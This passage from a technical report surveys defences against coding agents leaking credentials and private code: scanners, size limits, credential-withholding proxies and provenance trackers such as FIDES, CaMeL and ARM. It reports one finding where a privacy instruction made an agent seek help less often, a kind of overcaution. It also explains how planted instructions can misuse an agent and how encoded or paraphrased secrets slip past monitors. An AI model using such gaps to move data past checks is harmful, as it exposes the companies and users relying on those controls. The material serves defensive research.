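Even a short excerpt may contain the name of an internal project, package or server. Server names are easiest to list because they often share an ending, such as `.corp.example.com`. Project names are harder to scan for. If a company calls its new product "Phoenix", the scanner will flag searches about the city or an unrelated web framework. Shapira and colleagues considered choosing keywords accurately to be unrealistic in most cases.

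A program can build the list from the code instead. In *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that repairs software on a local machine and can send questions to a larger model in the cloud. To measure what leaked, they collected the identifiers, file names and paths that the local agent had already read. They then removed names from the standard library and other public sources, along with names too short or generic to identify anything.

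They counted how many of the remaining names appeared in each question, and how many five-token fragments of source code it copied. They also tested a sanitizer that replaces recognised names with placeholders before sending the question, then restores the real names in the reply:

| | Private names per question | Copied code fragments per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 4.42 | 8.4 |
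| After the sanitizer | 0.97 | 6.0 |

The sanitizer removed most of the names but left most of the copied code. It didn't appear to harm the repairs, as the agent solved 25.0% of the tasks with it and 24.6% without it. But the agent solved 25.3% with no outside help, so the experiment can't show whether placeholders make good advice harder to give.

The count of names includes only exact copies. If the model describes `tenant_rate_cache` as "the cache of prices for each customer", the count misses it, but an outsider still learns that the cache exists.

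### Limits on argument size

A size limit doesn't depend on recognising code, so it works equally well on files that nobody has fingerprinted. A cap of 200 characters on search queries would stop an agent from pasting in an entire file. Tools such as issue trackers need a much higher limit because error logs are long. The 5 KB threshold in AEGIS's exfiltration rule would let through about 125 lines of code at 40 characters a line.

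Even a strict limit lets a useful excerpt through. In Gurioli and colleagues' data, 60 tokens covered 30% of the average piece of code, and 9% of the pieces fit entirely within 60 tokens. The limit also has to apply to a running total across calls, as with partial leaks of a credential.

### Search queries

Search queries are usually too short for fingerprints, markers or size limits to help. They may contain no code at all and still reveal a great deal about a project, as in these invented examples:

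```
patient billing API retry after declined card
move invoice history to a new payment provider
medical records retention rules Germany
```

Together, the queries suggest that a company is building medical billing software, changing its payment provider and planning to enter the German market. A coding agent could also reasonably look up each of them.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 1,001 research tasks, most of which combined made-up private company documents with public web pages. A second model saw only the agent's web queries and tried to work out private facts from them. With a small Qwen model as the agent, the second model got at least one fact fully or partly right in 34.0% of runs. Telling the agent to protect private information reduced the rate to 25.5%, mainly because the agent searched less often. Training the agent only to complete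 more tasks raised the rate to 51.8%.

Training for both task success and privacy reduced leakage to 6.5%, and the agent completed 58.1% of the tasks, up from 48.7%. It searched more often but named the company in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9%. Adding a filter that removed every named entity cut leakage to 1.1%, but task success fell to 52.6%.

The percentages aren't estimates for ordinary coding work. Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the agent into leaking, and the tasks involved business documents, not code. The observer also saw every query in order, while a search company that receives a mixture of queries from many customers might learn less. The experiment still shows why checking one query at a time can miss the leak.

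Error messages are a common middle case because they often mix public and private names:

```
tenant_rate_cache.refresh failed: redis ConnectionError: too many connections
```

Redis is a widely used public database, so the search needs only the second half of the message. The internal function name at the start probably matches nothing on the public web. Removing it protects the project and may improve the results.

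The choice is harder when the agent finds an unfamiliar function and searches for its name to find out which package it comes from. The name may be private, but the search won't work without it. Jiang and colleagues found that a model can't reliably distinguish public names from private ones while rewriting a question, so they had it remove public names too, which would ruin many searches. A scanner with a list of the names in the project's open-source packages can do better by allowing those names and prompting the developer about the rest.

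### Describing code without quoting it

An agent can rephrase more freely when it asks another model a question than when it runs a search. Jiang and colleagues trained their local agent to describe private parts of a program by role and type. For example, it could ask whether "a user-scoped cache key" should also include the customer, without giving the key's real name.

The training examples came from another model, which rewrote questions from successful repairs. A rewrite was kept only if it contained fewer private names and the agent could still finish the repair after receiving the new answer. Without a scanner, the trained agent's questions contained an average of 1.20 private names and 5.9 copied fragments, which is slightly more names than with the sanitizer and about the same amount of code.

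The agent also solved 37.6% of the tasks, but it solved 36.2% without asking anyone, so most of the improvement came from training on successful repairs. Without the requirement that the repair still work, the questions contained fewer names, but the agent's success rate fell to 22.4%, probably because it had learned to leave out details that mattered.

Telling the untrained agent to rephrase did not work on these tasks. It asked for help in 1.4% of runs, down from 4.8%, and each question contained slightly more private names than before. Jiang and colleagues call this "privacy by silence". A company that tests a privacy instruction should measure leakage per question as well as total leakage.

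### *ToolMinimize*: what does the tool need?

Li and Xu begin with the tool's requirements. A weather service needs a city and a date, so their program, ToolMinimize, removes a hospital's name and street address from the request even though neither is secret in itself. It can change arguments in four ways:

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Removal | Delete an optional field that the tool doesn't need |
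| Generalization | Replace a street address with "New York, NY" |
| Substitution | Replace a real email address with `user@example.com` |
| Truncation | Round map coordinates or shorten a postcode |

ToolMinimize first finds sensitive items using patterns and lists, then checks the tool's schema, the formal description of its fields. A developer can mark the minimum that each tool needs. Otherwise, ToolMinimize treats required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary. It flags schemas that mark everything as necessary, since a dishonest operator could do this.

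Li and Xu measure the result with a "privacy cost", which adds up a score for each sensitive item:

privacy cost = Σ sensitivity × exposure × necessity

Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 4. Exposure ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement. The last factor is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. Replacing all three with the city reduces the total to 0.

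Li and Xu measured the 81–88% oversharing rate given earlier by sending 20 everyday requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B with ordinary instructions. Explicit privacy instructions reduced the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama.

They then ran 90 scenarios through GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, which produced 307 live tool calls. ToolMinimize reduced the privacy cost by 81.2% for Llama, 90.0% for GPT-4o and 92.0% for Claude. These percentages count only the items it detected. Its patterns found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, so the real reduction was probably smaller. In a separate test on 20 harmless scenarios, it raised false alarms in four and rewrote two.

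Li and Xu report 100% task validity for the live calls, meaning that every rewritten call still fitted the tool's schema and kept the fields marked as necessary. This measure doesn't cover whether the task succeeded. When they ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests that had lost an address they needed.

All the models are old now, and newer ones may send more data than they need, or less. Li and Xu measured personal and sensitive data, not source code, so neither the 81–88% figure nor the reductions apply to private code.

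The method could still help with some coding tools. A service that looks up security flaws in a package needs only the package's name and version, so a rewriter can delete an optional "context" field into which the model has pasted a whole file. The method helps less with a bug report, where the code is in a free-text field that the tool requires. ToolMinimize had the same difficulty with email, where it treated the entire message body as necessary and removed nothing.

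For email, Li and Xu asked GPT-4o whether the task needed each sensitive item in the text. This raised the reduction on live calls to 85.1–95.6% but added about 0.8 seconds per call. A version for code would first need to detect the private passages, with fingerprints or a list of names. It would also need to run on a model that the company trusts with its code.

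## Is it better to track data or withhold credentials than to scan?

A scanner has to recognise a secret in whatever form it leaves. Withholding the credential avoids this problem because the agent then has no credential to leak. Provenance tracking avoids it by recording the sources of each value and using them, rather than the value's appearance, to decide where it may go.

### Adding the credential after the agent writes the request

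When a company withholds credentials, the agent only names the service it wants to use. A separate component holds the real key and adds it to the request on the way out. In this invented example, an agent's script asks GitHub for a project's issues:

```
the script sends    GET api.github.com/repos/example/shop/issues
                    Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed

GitHub receives     GET api.github.com/repos/example/shop/issues
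                    Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-TOKEN
```

Anthropic recommends running a proxy of this kind outside the agent's environment. Its *Beyond permission prompts* says Claude Code on the web keeps git credentials and signing keys out of the sandbox where the agent works. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy for agents in local sandboxes, with a list of domains for each key. OpenAI offers "domain secrets" for its hosted shell. The model and its commands use a name such as `$API_KEY`, and a helper program substitutes the real value only for approved destinations.

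Encoding no longer matters, because the agent can only encode the stand-in. Debug output would also contain only the stand-in. Most of the careless leaks that Chen and colleagues found came from printed credentials, but a script in Docker's sandbox would print the stand-in `proxy-managed` instead.

Docker's proxy can also restrict a key to certain fields. For keys that developers register as "custom secrets", it replaces the stand-in with the real key only in chosen request headers, never in the body, so an agent that pastes the stand-in into a bug report doesn't reveal the key.

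### The September 2026 vault study

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests a vault that works this way. All five authors work for Corvic AI, and the vault is the company's product. The vault stores each credential in a "connector", a record that ties the credential to one web address. Code that the agent runs receives the connector's identifier but not the credential.

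On 27 September 2026, the team ran two experiments in the product's Python sandbox. One used a connector for GitHub and the other a connector for FRED, an economic data service. Test code searched the sandbox for credentials and sent requests to both the right service and several wrong ones:

| What the team checked | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 environment variables | No names or values that looked like secrets |
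| 12 common locations for credential files | No files there |
| The GitHub request as the code prepared it | No login header |
| GitHub | Accepted the request and recognised the account |
| Three sites that repeat back whatever they receive | No credential in the replies |
| OpenAI's API, which neither connector covered | Refused the request because it had no credential |
| Two internal addresses where cloud machines can get keys | No answer within six seconds |

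All 16 security probes gave the result the team had specified in advance. The connector's request to FRED failed because the vault put the key in a header and FRED expects it in the URL. No key leaked, and the team scored that failure separately from the security probes.

The study shows that this design can work, but its failure rate can't be estimated from 16 probes chosen by the product's maker. The team ran fixed test code and did not attack a model with prompt injection, which it calls the most valuable next step. It also didn't test redirects or a compromised destination. It searched for leaked credentials using known prefixes and keywords, so it could have missed a key in an unfamiliar format.

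### Placeholder proxies

KeyClaw is an open-source proxy between the agent software and the model's provider. It uses Gitleaks rules and an entropy test to find secrets in each outgoing request, then replaces them with placeholders. It restores the real values in the reply before the agent software receives it. The provider never receives the secrets KeyClaw detects, and the developer doesn't have to set up a connector for each service.

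By default, KeyClaw intercepts only traffic to model providers, so it doesn't inspect requests that tool calls send elsewhere. If the model writes a bug report that contains a placeholder, KeyClaw replaces the placeholder with the real key, and the agent software then sends the key to the issue tracker.

| Design | What the model receives | What the tool call contains | Where the real key goes |
|---|---|---|---|
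| KeyClaw | Placeholder | Real key | Wherever the tool call goes |
| Docker, OpenAI | Placeholder | Placeholder | Only to approved domains |

KeyClaw therefore protects against exposing keys to the provider, which a check on tool calls doesn't do, but it still needs an outbound scanner. A hook is a suitable place for the scanner because the arguments contain the original key by the time the hook runs.

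KeyClaw also depends on its detection rules, so any secret they miss goes to the provider unchanged. In its published example, each placeholder includes the first five characters of the secret. Revealing those characters does little to weaken a 40-character AWS secret, but it would leave only 17,576 possibilities for a random password of eight lower-case letters.

### What withholding leaves open

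An agent without a key can still misuse the actions that the key permits. If the proxy logs the agent in to GitHub, a planted instruction can make the agent delete a branch or post private code in a public issue. The proxy adds the token to those requests as usual. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. The threat from keys with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, while the threat from secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4.

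Tighter rules at the proxy can reduce misuse. *Caging the Agents* describes a proxy for healthcare agents that limits the number, size and destinations of requests, although an attacker who controls the agent can still use the proxy within those limits. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) go further by giving the agent permission for specific actions instead of access to a key. For example, an agent could be allowed to open an issue but not to delete a repository. They describe a prototype and a plan for testing it.

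Restricting where an agent can send data doesn't prevent theft if a permitted site can receive the stolen data. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a system that restricts which files and addresses each part of a coding agent can use. Two attacks still succeeded by sending a secret through a permitted destination. The paper proposes either tracking the data or never giving one component both sensitive data and a way to send it out.

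Withholding also doesn't protect credentials the agent can already read. OpenClaw is an agent program with its own placeholder system, but its developers warn that its file and shell tools can still read an unencrypted key on disk. Anthropic gives a similar warning about read-only access to source code. A company has to remove old keys from .env files, instruction files and logs before it can say that the agent has no credentials.

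Some credentials are also awkward to withhold. A proxy that only fills in a header doesn't suit any of the three credentials in the earlier bug report. The AWS secret is used to sign each request, so a component outside the sandbox would have to do the signing, and a database login usually doesn't use HTTP. A custom tool that runs outside the sandbox can handle both, but someone has to build and maintain it.

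### Following a value from its source

With provenance tracking, every value has a label that travels with it. The label can list who may read the value. Suppose an agent reports a failed deployment to a public issue tracker:

| Step | Value | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a private settings file | `DB_PASSWORD=EXAMPLE-PASSWORD` | Company staff |
| A tool converts the password to Base64 | `RVhBTVBMRS1QQVNTV09SRA==` | Company staff |
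| The agent puts the result in a public bug report | `RVhBTVBMRS1QQVNTV09SRA==` | Company staff, so the tracker blocks the call |

A pattern rule for `DB_PASSWORD` matches the file but not the bug report. Provenance tracking labels the value by where it came from rather than by its characters, so the label is the same in both. The label would also remain after encryption, translation or a summary in plain English, so provenance tracking can protect private source code as well as credentials.

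When a value has several sources, only people who may read all of them may read the result:

```
readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2)
allow the call only if   recipients ⊆ readers(argument)
```

If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one file and Ben, Cem and Dia may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both.

Tracking data also works when several agents share a job. In an example from *SafeFlow* (2026), one agent reads an SSH configuration file, another rewrites part of it and a third prepares an email. SafeFlow lets the earlier steps run but blocks the email because its contents came from a credential file.

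### FIDES and CaMeL

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a tracking system from Microsoft. FIDES labels each value for secrecy and trustworthiness. Since it can't determine which parts of the context influenced the model's output, it gives that output the combined label of everything in the context.

One sensitive document could then restrict the rest of the session. To avoid this, FIDES can store the document in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the document. A second model, which has no tools, can answer questions about the contents. If its answer is limited to yes or no, it reveals at most one bit, which the company's policy can allow.

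Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. Average task completion across the four settings shows the price of that protection:

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|
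| Basic agent, no policies | 84% |
| Basic agent with policies | 42% |
| FIDES with policies | 50% |

GPT-4o is old now, and FIDES did better with the stronger o1 model. The test also didn't include coding tasks, and FIDES hid text in it for being untrustworthy rather than secret. The results are therefore good evidence that FIDES helps against prompt injection, but weaker evidence that it helps against accidental leaks.

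CaMeL separates planning from reading more strictly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a restricted Python program. A second model reads untrusted material but can't change the plan. Another program runs the plan, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags against a policy before every tool call.

This separation suits tasks that the first model can plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that CaMeL can't handle a task if untrusted data determines which actions to take. Debugging is often like that, because the agent doesn't know which file to open until it has read the error.

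*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL's tags can also miss indirect influence. For example, a plan might change a setting only if a web page contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the setting keeps its "trusted" tag, even though the page determined its final value.

### Why tracking flags harmless calls

A coding agent usually starts by reading private code. A cautious tracker then labels everything the model writes as private. The search "payment error 401 invalid key" contains nothing private, but the tracker would still stop it from reaching a public search engine. Variables help less here than with email, because the agent has to read the code to fix it.

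Shell commands make the problem worse because they can read almost any file on the machine. A tracker has to treat a tool's output as if it depends on everything the tool might have read, so even the output of a harmless command may get the strictest label.

A company can ask a person to approve the calls that the policy blocks. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tell the agent about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo, this reduced approvals by up to a factor of 1.9 compared with FIDES. Part of the reduction comes from letting a person approve an untrusted document once instead of approving every action that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar blanket approval for private data because whether to approve its use depends on the situation. An agent with private code in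 its context could therefore still need approval for each search.

Trackers have to be this cautious because they can't see how the model uses what it reads. They record what the model read and wrote, but a search query could come from a private log or from the model's general knowledge. The activation probe described earlier doesn't solve this because it evaluates a whole prompt and can't trace a word in the output to a file.

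Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to estimate the influence instead. Their system, NeuroTaint, first compares the meaning of a tool call with the meaning of each earlier source. If it finds no match, it replaces a source with neutral text and asks another model to guess whether the agent would still have made the call. NeuroTaint works from logs after the session, so it can find a leak but not stop it.

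Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on 400 scenarios of their own, in half of which data from the source should affect the later call:

| System | False alarms | Missed flows |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 106 | 92 |
| NeuroTaint | 16 | 13 |

The FIDES result supports the concern about false alarms, but the comparison favours NeuroTaint because the test measures whether data actually flowed, while FIDES aims to block any call where it might have flowed. FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses. That could reflect how the team connected FIDES to those frameworks rather than a weakness in the method.

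### The Agentic Reference Monitor

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, combines scanning and tracking in one prototype, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM). It runs as an MCP proxy and checks every call in four layers, any of which can deny it:

| Layer | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Text over 10,000 characters, known credential formats, protected file paths, more than 100 calls to one tool in a session, and tools whose input format has changed |
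| Provenance graph | Calls that depend on untrusted data or follow a denied call |
| Rules based on the tool's fields | Over 100 characters in fields such as `comment` or `description`, and over 50 in optional text fields |
| Administrator's rules | Forbidden tools and argument values, and calls beyond a set budget |

The first layer is an ordinary scanner with a size limit of 10,000 characters, which is enough for 250 lines of private code at 40 characters a line. The third layer is far stricter and would reject most useful bug reports that have a `description` field.

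The provenance graph records each tool call, its result and the individual fields in that result. Links show which results went into which later calls. Every piece of data has one of five trust levels, from tool descriptions at the bottom to system instructions at the top, and a call gets the lowest level found among its sources:

trust(call) = min trust(source), over all direct and indirect sources

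By default, ARM denies a call if this value is below the level for trusted tool output. If an untrusted email goes through a formatting tool, the formatted text is still untrusted.

These levels measure trust, not secrecy, so the graph can miss accidental leaks. For example, an agent might read a key from a trusted local file, encode it and put it in a public bug report. The graph would not block the call, because every source is trusted. The credential patterns may not match the encoded key either, though other layers might still deny the call because of its length or an administrator's rule.

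### What a denied call reveals

Chinaei's main point is that a denial can itself leak information. In his example, an agent tries to read a protected password file and ARM blocks it. The error "permission denied", instead of "file not found", reveals that the file exists. If the agent then puts that fact in an email, neither a credential scanner nor an ordinary data tracker flags it, because no data came back from the file.

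ARM therefore records the denied call in the graph and links it to the next tool call, which it also denies. ARM can't detect whether the denial influenced that call, so it relies on the order of events instead. Chinaei acknowledges that this will block some harmless calls and miss leaks that happen several steps later.

The rule conflicts with the usual advice after a block, which is to remove the credential and try again. If an agent removes a password from a blocked bug report and resends the report, ARM would reject it because it is the next call after a denial. The published algorithm also records that rejection as a new denial, which would then block the third call, so a practical version needs a way to end the chain of denials. A simpler precaution is to give the same reply for protected files and missing ones, so that a denial reveals less.

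The evidence for ARM consists of three scenarios that Chinaei constructed:

| Scenario | Simple history check | ARM |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a fact it learned from a denial | Allowed | Denied |
| A formatting tool hides the untrusted source of some text | Allowed | Denied |
| A contact record has a trusted name but an untrusted email address | Allowed | Denied |

The history check tests only whether a value appeared earlier in the session. Chinaei built each scenario around something this check lacks, so the results show that the graph works as designed, but not how often it would help. The evaluation took under a millisecond per scenario, but it used no live model, and the paper gives no false-positive rate.

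### Keeping the scanner

A scanner can catch credentials that the other two defences miss. If a developer pastes a live key into a prompt, the vault can't withhold it, because the agent already has it. Tracking may also let it through, since FIDES treats the user's messages as public by default. A pattern rule can still match the key when the agent copies it into a tool call.

Withholding credentials also makes scanning easier. Normally, the scanner has to determine whether a payment key belongs in a payment request. If the scanner runs before a proxy that adds the key, legitimate requests contain only placeholders, so any real key indicates a problem. The scanner may still misidentify a commit ID as a key.

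A scanner can also label secrets for a tracker to follow. When a deployment log contains a token, the scanner can recognise and label the token while it is still in its original form. The tracker can then follow it through later changes that would make it unrecognisable to the scanner.

Docker already combines scanning with withholding. When its proxy inserts a custom secret into a request, it searches the reply for the original value and several encoded forms, because a service may repeat the request's headers in an error message and expose the secret to the agent. Docker warns that the search can miss a secret split across fields.

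### What each approach catches

The table assumes a scanner that runs as a hook, a vault that holds the service's key, and a tracker with secrecy and trust labels:

| Case | Scanning | Withholding | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats a live key that a developer pasted into the prompt | Catches it if the format is known | Misses it | Misses it if prompts count as public |
| A script sends the service's key to a stranger | Misses it, because the key isn't in the command | Prevents it, because the script has only a stand-in | Depends on whether the policy blocks the whole command |
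| The agent describes a private algorithm in a public issue | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the code has a private label |
| A planted instruction makes the agent delete a branch | Misses it | Misses it, because the proxy adds the token | Catches it if the policy requires trusted sources |

Of the three, only scanning works without knowing in advance where a secret is, but the secret has to be in a form the scanner can detect. Withholding credentials is the most dependable option for keys that the company can move out of the agent's reach, even when a script makes the request. Only data tracking can catch private information that the model has put into its own words, but it also blocks many of a coding agent's searches.
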